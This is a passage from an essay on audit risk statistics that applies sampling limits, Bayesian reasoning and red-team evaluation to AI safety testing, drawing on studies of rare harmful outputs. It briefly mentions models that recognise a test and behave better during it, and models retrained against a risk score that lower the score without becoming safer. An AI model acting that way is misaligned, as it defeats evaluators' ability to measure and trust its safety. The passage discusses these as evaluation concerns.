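Kinney's other correction concerns sound accounts that don't pass. Analytical review can throw up an odd-looking figure that has an innocent explanation, and a sample can contain errors that cancel out across the whole account. Kinney assumes that analytical review wrongly signals a material error in 5% of sound accounts and that detailed tests do so in 10%. The chance that a sound account comes through both is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, and with a prior of 25%:

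Posterior risk = 0.0075 ÷ (0.0075 + 0.75 × 0.855) = 0.0116

That is about 17% higher than Leslie's 0.0099. With a prior of 75%, the same formula gives 0.0952 where Leslie has 0.0826. (Kinney's text prints 0.0116 for this case too, evidently by mistake, since it also describes the result as 15.3% above Leslie's.)

A pass is less reassuring when the test wrongly flags more sound accounts. The same number of faulty accounts get through, but fewer sound ones do, so faulty accounts make up a larger share of the passes. In the extreme case, sound accounts would pass only 3% of the time, the same rate as faulty ones. A pass would then leave the probability of a fault unchanged, even though the auditor would still miss only 3% of faulty accounts.

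Johnstone concludes that interpreting an acceptance or a rejection requires both error rates, the chance of rejecting a sound balance and the chance of accepting a faulty one. Auditing standards focus on wrong acceptance. If an auditor reports only that the tests would have caught 97% of faults, the reader still needs to know how often they would reject a sound balance.

The effect is probably smaller in a finished audit than Kinney's numbers suggest. Kinney counts as a false alarm both a wrongly qualified opinion and any signal that leads the auditor to extend the work or change the plan. But if the auditor investigates the signal, finds an innocent explanation and passes the accounts, they still end up among the accounts that passed. Kinney's correction fits best where the reader knows that no test gave any warning.

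A failed test can mislead in a similar way. *Statistically incoherent hypothesis tests in auditing* (Johnstone, 1994) shows that a balance that only just fails a conventional test can have evidence in its favour. In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether 1% of a company's invoices are wrong, which would be tolerable, or 3%, which would be material. The auditor checks 1,000 invoices and rejects the accounts if 16 or more are wrong, because that would happen less than 5% of the time at a true rate of 1%. But 16 is much closer to the 10 errors expected at 1% than to the 30 expected at 3%, and is about 12 times more likely at the lower rate. Finding exactly 16 errors should therefore make the auditor more confident in the accounts than before, even though they fail the test.

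### Faults near the material threshold

The calculations so far have covered only accounts with either no error or an error of exactly the material amount. Leslie used a range of possible errors instead, to see how much this simplification mattered. In Leslie's calculations, an error rate of 3% is material, the auditor checks 115 items, and the accounts pass only if all 115 are correct. Accounts with an error rate of exactly 3% have a 3% chance of passing, as before.

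When Leslie spread the prior over error rates from 0 to 4%, with most of the weight near the threshold and a quarter above it, posterior risk rose from 0.0099 to 0.0430. A similar spread with three-quarters of the weight above the threshold raised it from 0.0826 to 0.2464. The cause is much the same as with false alarms. Accounts with an error rate of 2% are sound in the auditor's sense, but fewer than 10% of them would produce 115 correct items, so few of them are among the accounts that pass. When Leslie moved the peak of the first distribution down to half the material amount, the risk fell to 0.0169.

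The most extreme case puts half the prior probability one dollar below the threshold and half one dollar above it. The posterior risk after the test is then 50%, the same as before. No auditor could distinguish the two amounts with a sample of that size, and the difference would hardly matter to a reader.

Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt (2001), in *The impact of false rejection risk on posterior audit risk measurement*, treat the problem more generally through a test's power function, which gives the probability of rejecting an account for each size of error it might contain. They argue that unless this probability jumps at the material amount, the tests don't affect posterior risk, which depends only on inherent and control risk. That seems too strong for ordinary cases, since a test with a smoothly rising power function still shifts the odds against large errors. But it holds for errors close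 to the threshold, and Kinney's doubts about the value of a continuous model don't answer this point, because they were about how the formulas compare in sample size, while Leslie's figures show the risk changing with the sample held constant.

### The effect on testing, and the case for the simpler formula

An auditor who aims for a posterior risk of 3% needs a different amount of testing from one who aims for a joint risk of 3%. The earlier example of picking single pounds from £10 million of customer debts, where £500,000 is material, can put this in numbers. If controls again miss 30% of errors and analytical review misses 40%, the auditor needs the following number of picks:

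| Formula | Prior of 25% | Prior of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| SAS 39 (ignores the prior) | 28 | 28 |
| SAS 47 (joint risk) | 0 | 22 |
| Leslie's posterior risk | 6 | 48 |
| Posterior risk with Kinney's false alarms | 9 | 51 |

At the lower prior, all the formulas that include the prior allow much less testing than SAS 39. At the higher prior, SAS 47 still reduces the sample, as Leslie complained, while the posterior formulas enlarge it. The gap is even wider in one of Leslie's calculations. If the prior is 90%, and controls and analytical review each miss 30% of errors, achieving a posterior risk of 5% requires more than four and a half times the SAS 39 sample.

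Kinney did not think this put the public in much danger. An auditor who strongly expected material errors would probably estimate their size so that the company could adjust its accounts, or ask the company to correct them first, rather than test for their absence. On this view, the formula is a planning tool for ordinary cases, and the high priors for which it works poorly belong to a different kind of work.

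Leslie agreed with much of this, and called it foolish to take a sample that passes only if it contains no errors when the prior is so high. An auditor who believes that an error exists should try to find it, starting with a small sample and enlarging it if the error doesn't turn up. Common practice was to enlarge the sample only after finding errors. But Leslie didn't accept that planning was a separate matter. If the auditor plans with one formula and never calculates the risk at the end, a clean sample leads to a clean opinion and everyone assumes that the audit met its target.

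Leslie also anticipated the reply that SAS 39 is cautious overall because it causes too much testing in most audits and too little in only a few. But extra testing at other companies does not help people who lose money in a badly audited one.

Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt lend the defenders some support, concluding that with careful planning, false alarms contribute very little to posterior risk, and planned and posterior risk hardly differ. This gives a careful auditor good reason to keep using the simpler formula. It helps a reader less, because the standard opinion doesn't disclose the auditor's prior or how carefully the auditor planned.

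### Where the prior comes from

Leslie builds the prior from inherent risk and preventive controls, which stop errors from arising. One example compares a financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities with a firm that makes concrete supports weighing at least two tons each. Securities left on office tables would soon disappear, so the prior for theft is low only if the institution has vaults, guards and careful records. Theft of the concrete is unlikely even without a fence, so its prior is low. The prior for a valuation error may be higher for the concrete, because it contains special German steel that the firm buys by weight in a foreign currency, while the securities have published prices.

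This reasoning is sensible, but it gives a rating of "low", "moderate" or "high", and the formula requires a number. Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, show how an auditor might get one. In their example, an auditor wants to establish that no more than 3% of a company's purchase orders have an incorrect signature, and has rated inherent and control risk as medium. The audit firm's guide allows a sample 33 items smaller for that rating. Derks and colleagues therefore treat the rating as equivalent to having already checked 33 orders and found no errors, which gives a prior probability of 35.5% that the error rate is above 3%. The auditor then checks 99 orders and finds no errors, which lowers that probability to 1.7%.

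The arithmetic is exact, but the figure of 33 comes from a firm's manual. Unless someone has compared past ratings with the errors found later, there is no evidence that it matches how often medium-risk companies have bad purchase orders.

Assuming ignorance doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing a prior, because there are several ways to express ignorance as a probability. With only two possibilities, sound and faulty, the usual choice is 50% each. Leslie also tried treating every error rate from 0 to 99% as equally likely. If an error rate of 3% or more is material, this prior gives a 97% chance that the accounts are materially wrong. Yet a sample of 100 correct items brings the posterior risk down to 4.7%, because most of the 97% belongs to error rates such as 20% or 60%, which such a sample almost completely rules out. If the whole 97% were on an error rate of exactly 3%, with the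 other 3% still spread over the lower rates, the posterior risk after the same sample would be about 75%. A prior therefore has to describe how large the suspected fault is as well as how likely it is.

An auditor can avoid this argument by reporting the evidence without the prior odds. Derks and colleagues recommend the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the sample is if the claim is true than if it is false. In their example it is about 31, which they class as very strong evidence. Readers can multiply it by their own prior odds. But the Bayes factor depends on how the auditor spreads the prior across the error rates within each possibility. If the auditor treats every error rate as equally likely, the same 99 correct orders give a Bayes factor of roughly 650, because the "false" side then includes many error rates at which that sample would be very unlikely. Derks and colleagues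 admit that auditors rarely use Bayesian statistics.

### Belief functions

SAS 47 permitted auditors to set inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. This is cautious in the multiplied formula, but in the posterior formula it means the auditor is certain of a fault, so no clean result could justify a pass. In *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities*, Fukukawa and Mock call the practice problematic because an auditor at the planning stage has little evidence and is rarely certain of anything.

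The auditor presumably uses "maximum" to mean "I have no evidence that this is sound". Ordinary probability has no separate way to express this lack of evidence. Srivastava gives the example of an auditor who has read a company's security policies and finds that they give modest support, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, to the claim that its information system is secure. If 0.3 is a probability, the probability that the system is insecure must be 0.7, although the auditor has seen nothing to suggest that it is insecure.

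The theory of belief functions, which Dempster and Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the auditor leave the 0.7 uncommitted. The auditor divides a total of 1 among evidence that there is a fault, evidence that there is none, and a remainder that supports neither. *Belief* in a fault is the weight of evidence that there is one, here zero. *Plausibility* of a fault is that weight plus the remainder, here 0.7, and it measures how far the evidence is from ruling out a fault.

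In 1992 Srivastava and Shafer proposed treating audit risk as the plausibility of a material misstatement. To combine independent pieces of evidence, they used Dempster's rule. It multiplies the weights from each piece, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up what is left so that it adds to 1. If every piece of evidence supports the accounts and none counts against them, nothing is contradictory. Room for a fault then remains only where all the evidence is uncommitted, so the plausibility of a fault is the product of the uncommitted weights:

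Audit risk = IR × CR × AP × TD

Here AP is the risk that analytical procedures miss an error, and TD is the risk that tests of details miss one. The formula resembles the one in SAS 47 but has a different meaning. Setting inherent risk at 100% now means that the auditor has no evidence about it. With that setting and Leslie's other factors, the formula gives a plausibility of 3%.

The approaches differ most clearly at an inherent risk of 95%. If the auditor has only slight evidence (0.05) that the accounts are sound and none that they are faulty, Leslie's three checks reduce the plausibility of a fault to 0.0285, the same as the joint risk in the table. If the auditor instead has strong evidence of a fault (0.95) and leaves 0.05 uncommitted, the checks contradict most of that evidence. After Dempster's rule removes the contradictions, belief in a fault is 0.363, which equals Leslie's posterior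 risk, and plausibility is 0.382. Much of the disagreement over the two formulas may therefore come from using 95% both when there is little evidence that the accounts are sound and when there is strong evidence that they are faulty.

The 1992 formula covers only the case in which no evidence points to a fault. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* (Srivastava and Mock, 2010) extends it to cases with evidence both for and against a fault, and an auditor needs this extension when weighing results at the end of an audit. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the 0.3 for reading a policy document is as much a judgement as any prior.

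There is a little evidence on whether the approach suits auditors. Fukukawa and Mock cite a study by Monroe and Ng in which auditors' intuitive assessments of audit risk were inconsistent with the traditional model but not significantly different from a belief-function one. They also cite research finding that most auditors reasoned in a way consistent with probability but had difficulty revising their views as Bayes' theorem requires. In their own experiment, 48 auditors from large Japanese firms assessed three claims about a toolmaker's customer debts, before and after seeing evidence, using either beliefs or probabilities. The two groups judged the evidence to be about equally strong. On one of the claims, more of those using probabilities treated supporting evidence as neutral or as counting against the claim, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Neither group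 combined its three assessments into an overall one as logic requires.

### When there is no record of past cases

A large accounting firm could in principle estimate the prior probability of a fault from thousands of earlier audits. Nobody can do this for a new kind of claim, so each approach leaves something out.

With inherent risk at 100% and Leslie's other factors, the multiplied formula still gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of audits that end in a wrong pass. Even with that limit, posterior risk could be anywhere between zero and 100%.

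The posterior formula can also be used in reverse, to find the highest prior that keeps the posterior risk acceptable. With Leslie's miss rates and Kinney's false alarms, a clean result is 28.5 times more likely for sound accounts than for faulty ones, so posterior risk stays at or below 5% as long as the prior is no higher than 60%. A reader who can't choose between priors of 10% and 30% may still be quite sure that the prior is below 60%, which is enough to conclude that the risk is within 5%. If opinion is divided on whether the prior is below the limit, the reader needs stronger evidence than the pass. The calculation also requires estimates of the miss rates. Auditors of AI models can measure theirs by planting faults and counting how many they find, though this doesn't reveal how common such faults are in models that nobody has tampered with.

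Belief functions allow an auditor to start with no evidence, setting belief at zero and plausibility at 100%, and then report how far each piece of evidence narrows the gap between them. This is the most candid way to describe a first audit of its kind. But a plausibility of 3% does not mean that three in every hundred such claims should be expected to turn out false, so an insurer setting a premium for that risk would still need a probability.

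## Why more testing does not bring the risk to zero

An auditor can miss a fault for two kinds of reason. The first is *sampling risk*, the danger that the items examined don't represent the rest. If 3% of a company's invoices are false and the auditor picks 50 at random, all 50 will be genuine about one time in five. The second is *non-sampling risk*, which covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion, such as using the wrong test or misreading the result. For example, an auditor may examine a false invoice and pass it because it matches a delivery note that the same person forged.

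According to Derks (2023) in *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing*, auditors have had to accept sampling risk since the late nineteenth century, when companies grew too large for anyone to confirm every transaction. More testing reduces this risk at a rate auditors can calculate. It does much less to reduce non-sampling risk, because an auditor who is using the wrong test will not correct the mistake by repeating it on more transactions.

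### What a clean sample supports

The auditor who picked single pounds from £10 million of customer debts had a chance of 0.95ⁿ of missing the fault, because 5% of the pounds were fictitious. In general, if a fraction *p* of all items is faulty and the auditor makes *n* independent random picks, the chance that every pick is sound is:

Chance of a miss = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a fault rate of 5%, the chance that a sample of 60 is clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If 5% or more of the items were faulty, a clean sample of 60 would occur less than one time in twenty. Auditors express this as 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. The 59 picks in the earlier example are enough for the same confidence. For 90% confidence, about 45 are enough, the figure *CORE-RL* (2026) gives for test runs of a simulated robot.

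In 1972, SAP 54 gave an example with a tolerable error rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, and SAS 39 later added the sample size, 60. According to Kinney, the number was meant to show auditors who didn't use statistics that 5 or 10 items were too few, even if none had errors. Leslie complained that auditors had taken the example for a rule. Kinney replied that Leslie cited no evidence, and that if auditors had done this, it had probably made samples larger.

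To find the highest fault rate that a clean sample of any size leaves open, set the chance of a miss to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is slightly conservative, giving a limit of 15% for 20 clean tests when the exact limit is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the exact figure after finding no false detections among 20 components. Doubling the number of clean tests halves the limit, but no finite number brings it to zero.

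The 95% is how often the method would expose a bad population. After any clean result, the probability that the population is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

### AI systems at a billion uses a day

Suppose an AI system gives acceptable answers to 10,000 prompts chosen at random from those it will receive. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If it receives a billion prompts a day, the clean result is compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

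Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and this still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. That many failures might be tolerable if they were clumsy translations, but not if they were workable instructions for a weapon. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, as many prompts as the system handles in three days of use.

Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a test without failing. The smallest test here has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The 2,100-prompt test is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed.

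| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean answers cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is again half that, even 100,000 clean tests can't cut the odds by half. Existing tests can therefore support claims about common failures, but a clean result is very weak evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

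### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this difficulty with aircraft controls long before chatbots were audited. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines how long it would take to test software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target at 95% confidence through failure-free testing alone would take three times as long.

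Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. Without other evidence in its favour, software that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of running for another equal period without failure. For separate tests, if all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, a system that has passed *n* tests will pass the next *N* with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *N* + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of passing another 10,000 is almost exactly one half, and the chance of passing a billion is about 1 in 100,000. This prior is pessimistic because it gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails, but an auditor who wants to use a more optimistic one has to justify it with something other than the tests.

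One workaround Butler and Finelli considered is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, removing bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other way is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that an error gets through only if enough versions make it at once. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a very low combined rate. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as multiplying inherent and control risk without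 asking whether one affects the other. And showing that versions fail independently at very low rates would take centuries of testing.

Systems that people use rarely and auditors can test quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Popular AI systems don't qualify for this exception, because their users send prompts faster than any auditor could check the answers. A few million tests are still feasible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected more than three million answers from each of five small models and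 had another model grade them. For failures that a machine can recognise, limits near one in a million are therefore feasible, but one in a billion is not.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and harmful help the next. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Testing each prompt once can also mislead auditors about the model's usual behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that, for about 7.5% of prompts, a single answer from the same model leads to a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers. If an auditor can't test enough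 to see a rare failure, it may be possible to predict it from near misses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. They then plot the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, against how rare such prompts are. The points tend to fall near a straight line, and they extend the line to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

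The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is much better than the 72% for a simpler statistical method, but a 95% limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. An auditor can therefore use such a forecast as an estimate, but not as a substitute for the limit.

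Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for prompt sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, and assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to messages labeled "toxic" that real users had sent to chatbots, and forecast how likely a model was to open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried.

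Their explanation is that a small test can miss a whole kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line drawn through only the ordinary prompts does not account for the attacks. The chance of missing an unusual kind of prompt is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the frequency of that kind. Extrapolation therefore doesn't remove sampling risk, because the auditor must still sample every kind of prompt that matters.

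Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures follow the line. The retraining reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages. As they acknowledge, a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so an auditor would need to check the model with other measurements.

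### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three requires random, independent tests from the population that the claim is about. AI tests rarely meet this condition. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Without reason to think a model behaves alike on both, a clean result on the test prompts places no limit on failures on real queries. Similarly, ten thousand clean tests in English do not show how often a system fails in Welsh. Test results also place no limit on failures in real use if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it, or if the system changes after the test.

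Kaur compared the test prompts with real queries from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show that the prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so people outside the companies can't easily check whether they do.

Attackers cause a deeper problem because they choose prompts that work. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets past a system's safeguards. If prompts arrived at random, a billion prompts a day would produce about 100 failures a day. But once someone finds such a prompt and posts it online, the number of failures depends on how many people copy it, not on the original rate.

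Finding a wording that makes a harmful answer more likely may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ordinary language, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

Failures also cluster. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand clean tests then provide only as much evidence as about 2,900 independent ones, and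 the limit of 300,000 failures a day rises to about a million. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation but is firm that clustering always makes a clean result more likely for a given failure rate, and so less informative.

Estimates of the remaining risk can depend heavily on what is counted as one independent test. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) took software solutions written by AI agents and regraded them under new restrictions. Every solution that could be graded kept its passing verdict. For one group of solutions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that would lose that verdict is 4.95% if every solution is treated as an independent test. But these solutions came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the limit is 11.29% of tasks. The researchers also could not evaluate 13 solutions, and counting those as failures raises the limit for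 solutions to 27.17%.

### Targeted tests and the limit they give up

Auditors can target their tests instead of choosing them at random. A financial auditor looks first at the largest and oddest payments, and AI companies employ "red teams" to attack their own models. If failures are rare, people who know where to look will find more of them than they would with random prompts.

A clean result from a good attack can also be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur gives an invented example in which a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with random prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers, if an unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

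However, the auditor has to know both percentages. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Auditors can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking one they know is unsafe. Kaur says that companies routinely build such models but almost never report the result, and that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate. Auditors can also easily overcount their tests. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one campaign, not a hundred independent tests.

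Searching deliberately for failures makes them easier to find, but it doesn't give the auditor an upper limit on how often they occur in use. An auditor who finds no errors in the 20 largest payments can't calculate an error rate for the other 10,000, and a red team that finds one dangerous prompt has shown that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search may find failures too rare to matter, or may find nothing because it was aimed at the wrong place.

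Whether an auditor should replace random prompts with deliberate attacks depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that attackers can't get help with a weapon, the auditor should make the switch, because a limit based on random prompts is of little use there. If the claim is that ordinary patients seldom get a wrong drug dose, the auditor needs a random sample of real questions, and deliberate attacks can't replace it.

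Sometimes an auditor can search for failures and still estimate how often they occur. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of a model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They collect answers from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers.

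The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors often lack, and it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Its results also depend on the model that judges which answers are harmful, so a systematic mistake by that model will affect every estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the altered copy. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to the partial answers that look most likely to end in a failure.

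*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating still rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in very small models. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero, although it was above zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. For an audit of a catastrophic risk, an overestimate is clearly preferable to a false zero, which looks just like a clean result.

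### Examining every item

With modern software, an auditor can sometimes check every invoice recorded in a company's books. That removes sampling risk for the recorded invoices, but it won't reveal an invoice that was left out. In the study of coding agents, the group with the 4.95% limit came from a pool of 91 tasks. A clean result on all 91 would still have left a limit of 3.24% for the wider class of tasks they represented. Nobody can list every prompt an AI system might receive, so an auditor can't examine a complete set to support a claim about future use.

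Even when a complete set exists, the auditor can measure the wrong thing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* describes an evaluation that graded the size of planted faults by how much of a component's definition had changed. A measure based on traffic predicted the results better. Testing more components with the original measure would have produced more precise figures for the weaker predictor.

Two careful examinations of the same records can reach opposite conclusions, as happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who had not reoffended, the program had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others, and concluded that it was discriminatory. The developer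 replied that the program was fair because its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Adding more defendants to the data would have made both sides surer of their figures, but it would not have settled which kind of fairness a court should require.

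## Concealment by the audited party and silence by the auditor

When a clerk mistypes an invoice, the mistake could be anywhere, and the auditor's chance of finding it depends on the test. A manager who invents an invoice can pick a size and date that the auditor is likely to overlook, forge a matching delivery note, and tell the warehouse staff what to say if anyone asks. The chance of finding that invoice also depends on how well the manager has predicted the audit.

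The auditor may also find the false invoice and keep quiet. The formulas for audit risk leave this out because they assume that, for every fault found, the auditor either reports it or gets it corrected.

### Error and fraud

Fraud, unlike error, is intentional, as staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. Auditors must seek reasonable assurance against both, but they are more likely to miss a material fraud than a material error, according to ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud. The standard also treats fraud by managers as harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can change the records and overrule the controls.

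AS 2401, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, gives forgery and collusion as reasons why a properly conducted audit can miss a fraud. Auditors normally gain confidence when several sources agree, but if a sales manager, a warehouse supervisor and a customer are colluding, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's statement. Evidence from outside the company can also be false, as it was at the German payments company Wirecard.

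Forgery can make even a large random sample ineffective. In the earlier example of £10 million of customer debts, 59 random picks had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500,000 fictitious pounds. Suppose the auditor mistakes a fake invoice for a real one nine times in ten, independently each time. Each pick then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud instead of 5%, and 59 picks have a 74% chance of missing it. The auditor would need 598 picks to bring that risk back down to 5%. If the forgeries are perfect, no number of picks is enough, and the auditor needs another test, such as visiting the customers.

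The SEC staff tell auditors who suspect fraud to think about which kinds of procedure would expose it, rather than "default to merely increasing sample sizes". They also object to the motto "trust but verify", because an auditor who starts by trusting the managers may be too easily satisfied by the evidence they produce. The warning signs they list include large invoices with vague descriptions and "new" evidence that turns up late in the audit to settle an awkward question.

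### When the manager anticipates the audit

The audit risk model assumes that the auditor sets detection risk. In 1985 Fellingham and Newman argued that this assumption fails when the manager can respond to the audit. *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (Cook, 1996) describes their model as the first to analyse the strategic interaction between a manager and an auditor during an audit. The manager decides how much effort to put into the company's controls, and more effort means fewer errors. The auditor decides whether to pay to examine that effort, and then whether to give a clean opinion. Each bears costs that depend on whether the accounts contain an error and whether the auditor objects. The risk of a wrong pass depends on both sides' choices, and for some costs each side does best by choosing at random.

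In a simple invented case, a manager gains £1 million from a fraud that goes unnoticed and loses £4 million if the auditor finds it. A routine audit never finds the fraud, and an extended audit always does. If the auditor extends one audit in five, the expected gain from fraud (0.8 × £1 million) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £4 million), so a manager who cares only about money is indifferent between fraud and honesty.

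If the auditor extends 25% of audits, and managers know it, fraud doesn't pay and nobody commits it. If the auditor extends only 15%, fraud pays, every manager commits it, and 85% of audits end in a wrong pass. An auditor who had previously seen fraud at 5% of companies and applied the audit risk model would have expected wrong passes in only about 4% of audits (0.05 × 0.85). This estimate is too low because the model assumes that the fraud rate stays at 5% when the auditor changes the testing. Real managers differ in greed, nerve and knowledge of the auditor's plans, so fraud would rise less abruptly as the auditor extended fewer audits.

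Neither of those testing rates is likely to last. If nobody commits fraud, the auditor can save money by extending fewer audits, and if everybody does, the auditor has good reason to extend them all. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose an extended audit costs the auditor an extra £50,000 and a missed fraud costs £1 million. The extra work then breaks even when 5% of managers commit fraud, which is the equilibrium rate. At that equilibrium, the auditor extends a random 20% of audits, and 4% of all audits end in a wrong pass.

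Heavier penalties for fraud can increase wrong passes. If a manager who is caught loses £9 million instead of £4 million, the auditor needs to extend only one audit in ten to make fraud unattractive. The fraud rate stays at 5%, because it depends on the auditor's costs, so wrong passes rise to 4.5%. Halving the cost of an extended audit halves both the fraud rate and the wrong passes, although the auditor extends no more audits than before.

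Detection risk in this equilibrium is 80%, so it is a little too strong to call it undefined against such an opponent, as some critics would. But the figure depends on both parties' strategies, so an auditor can't set it first and then plan the work, as the audit risk model requires. Cook adds that some sets of costs have more than one equilibrium. In those cases, even an auditor who knew everyone's costs might be unable to calculate a single value for audit risk.

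Game theory and the older approach, which treats errors as chance events, sometimes lead to opposite predictions. In a model by Newman and Noel, the auditor sees an imperfect signal of whether an account is wrong and decides whether to reject it. If it becomes more important to avoid rejecting sound accounts, the auditor rejects fewer accounts under the older approach. In the game, managers expect this leniency and leave more errors in, so the auditor ends up rejecting more accounts.

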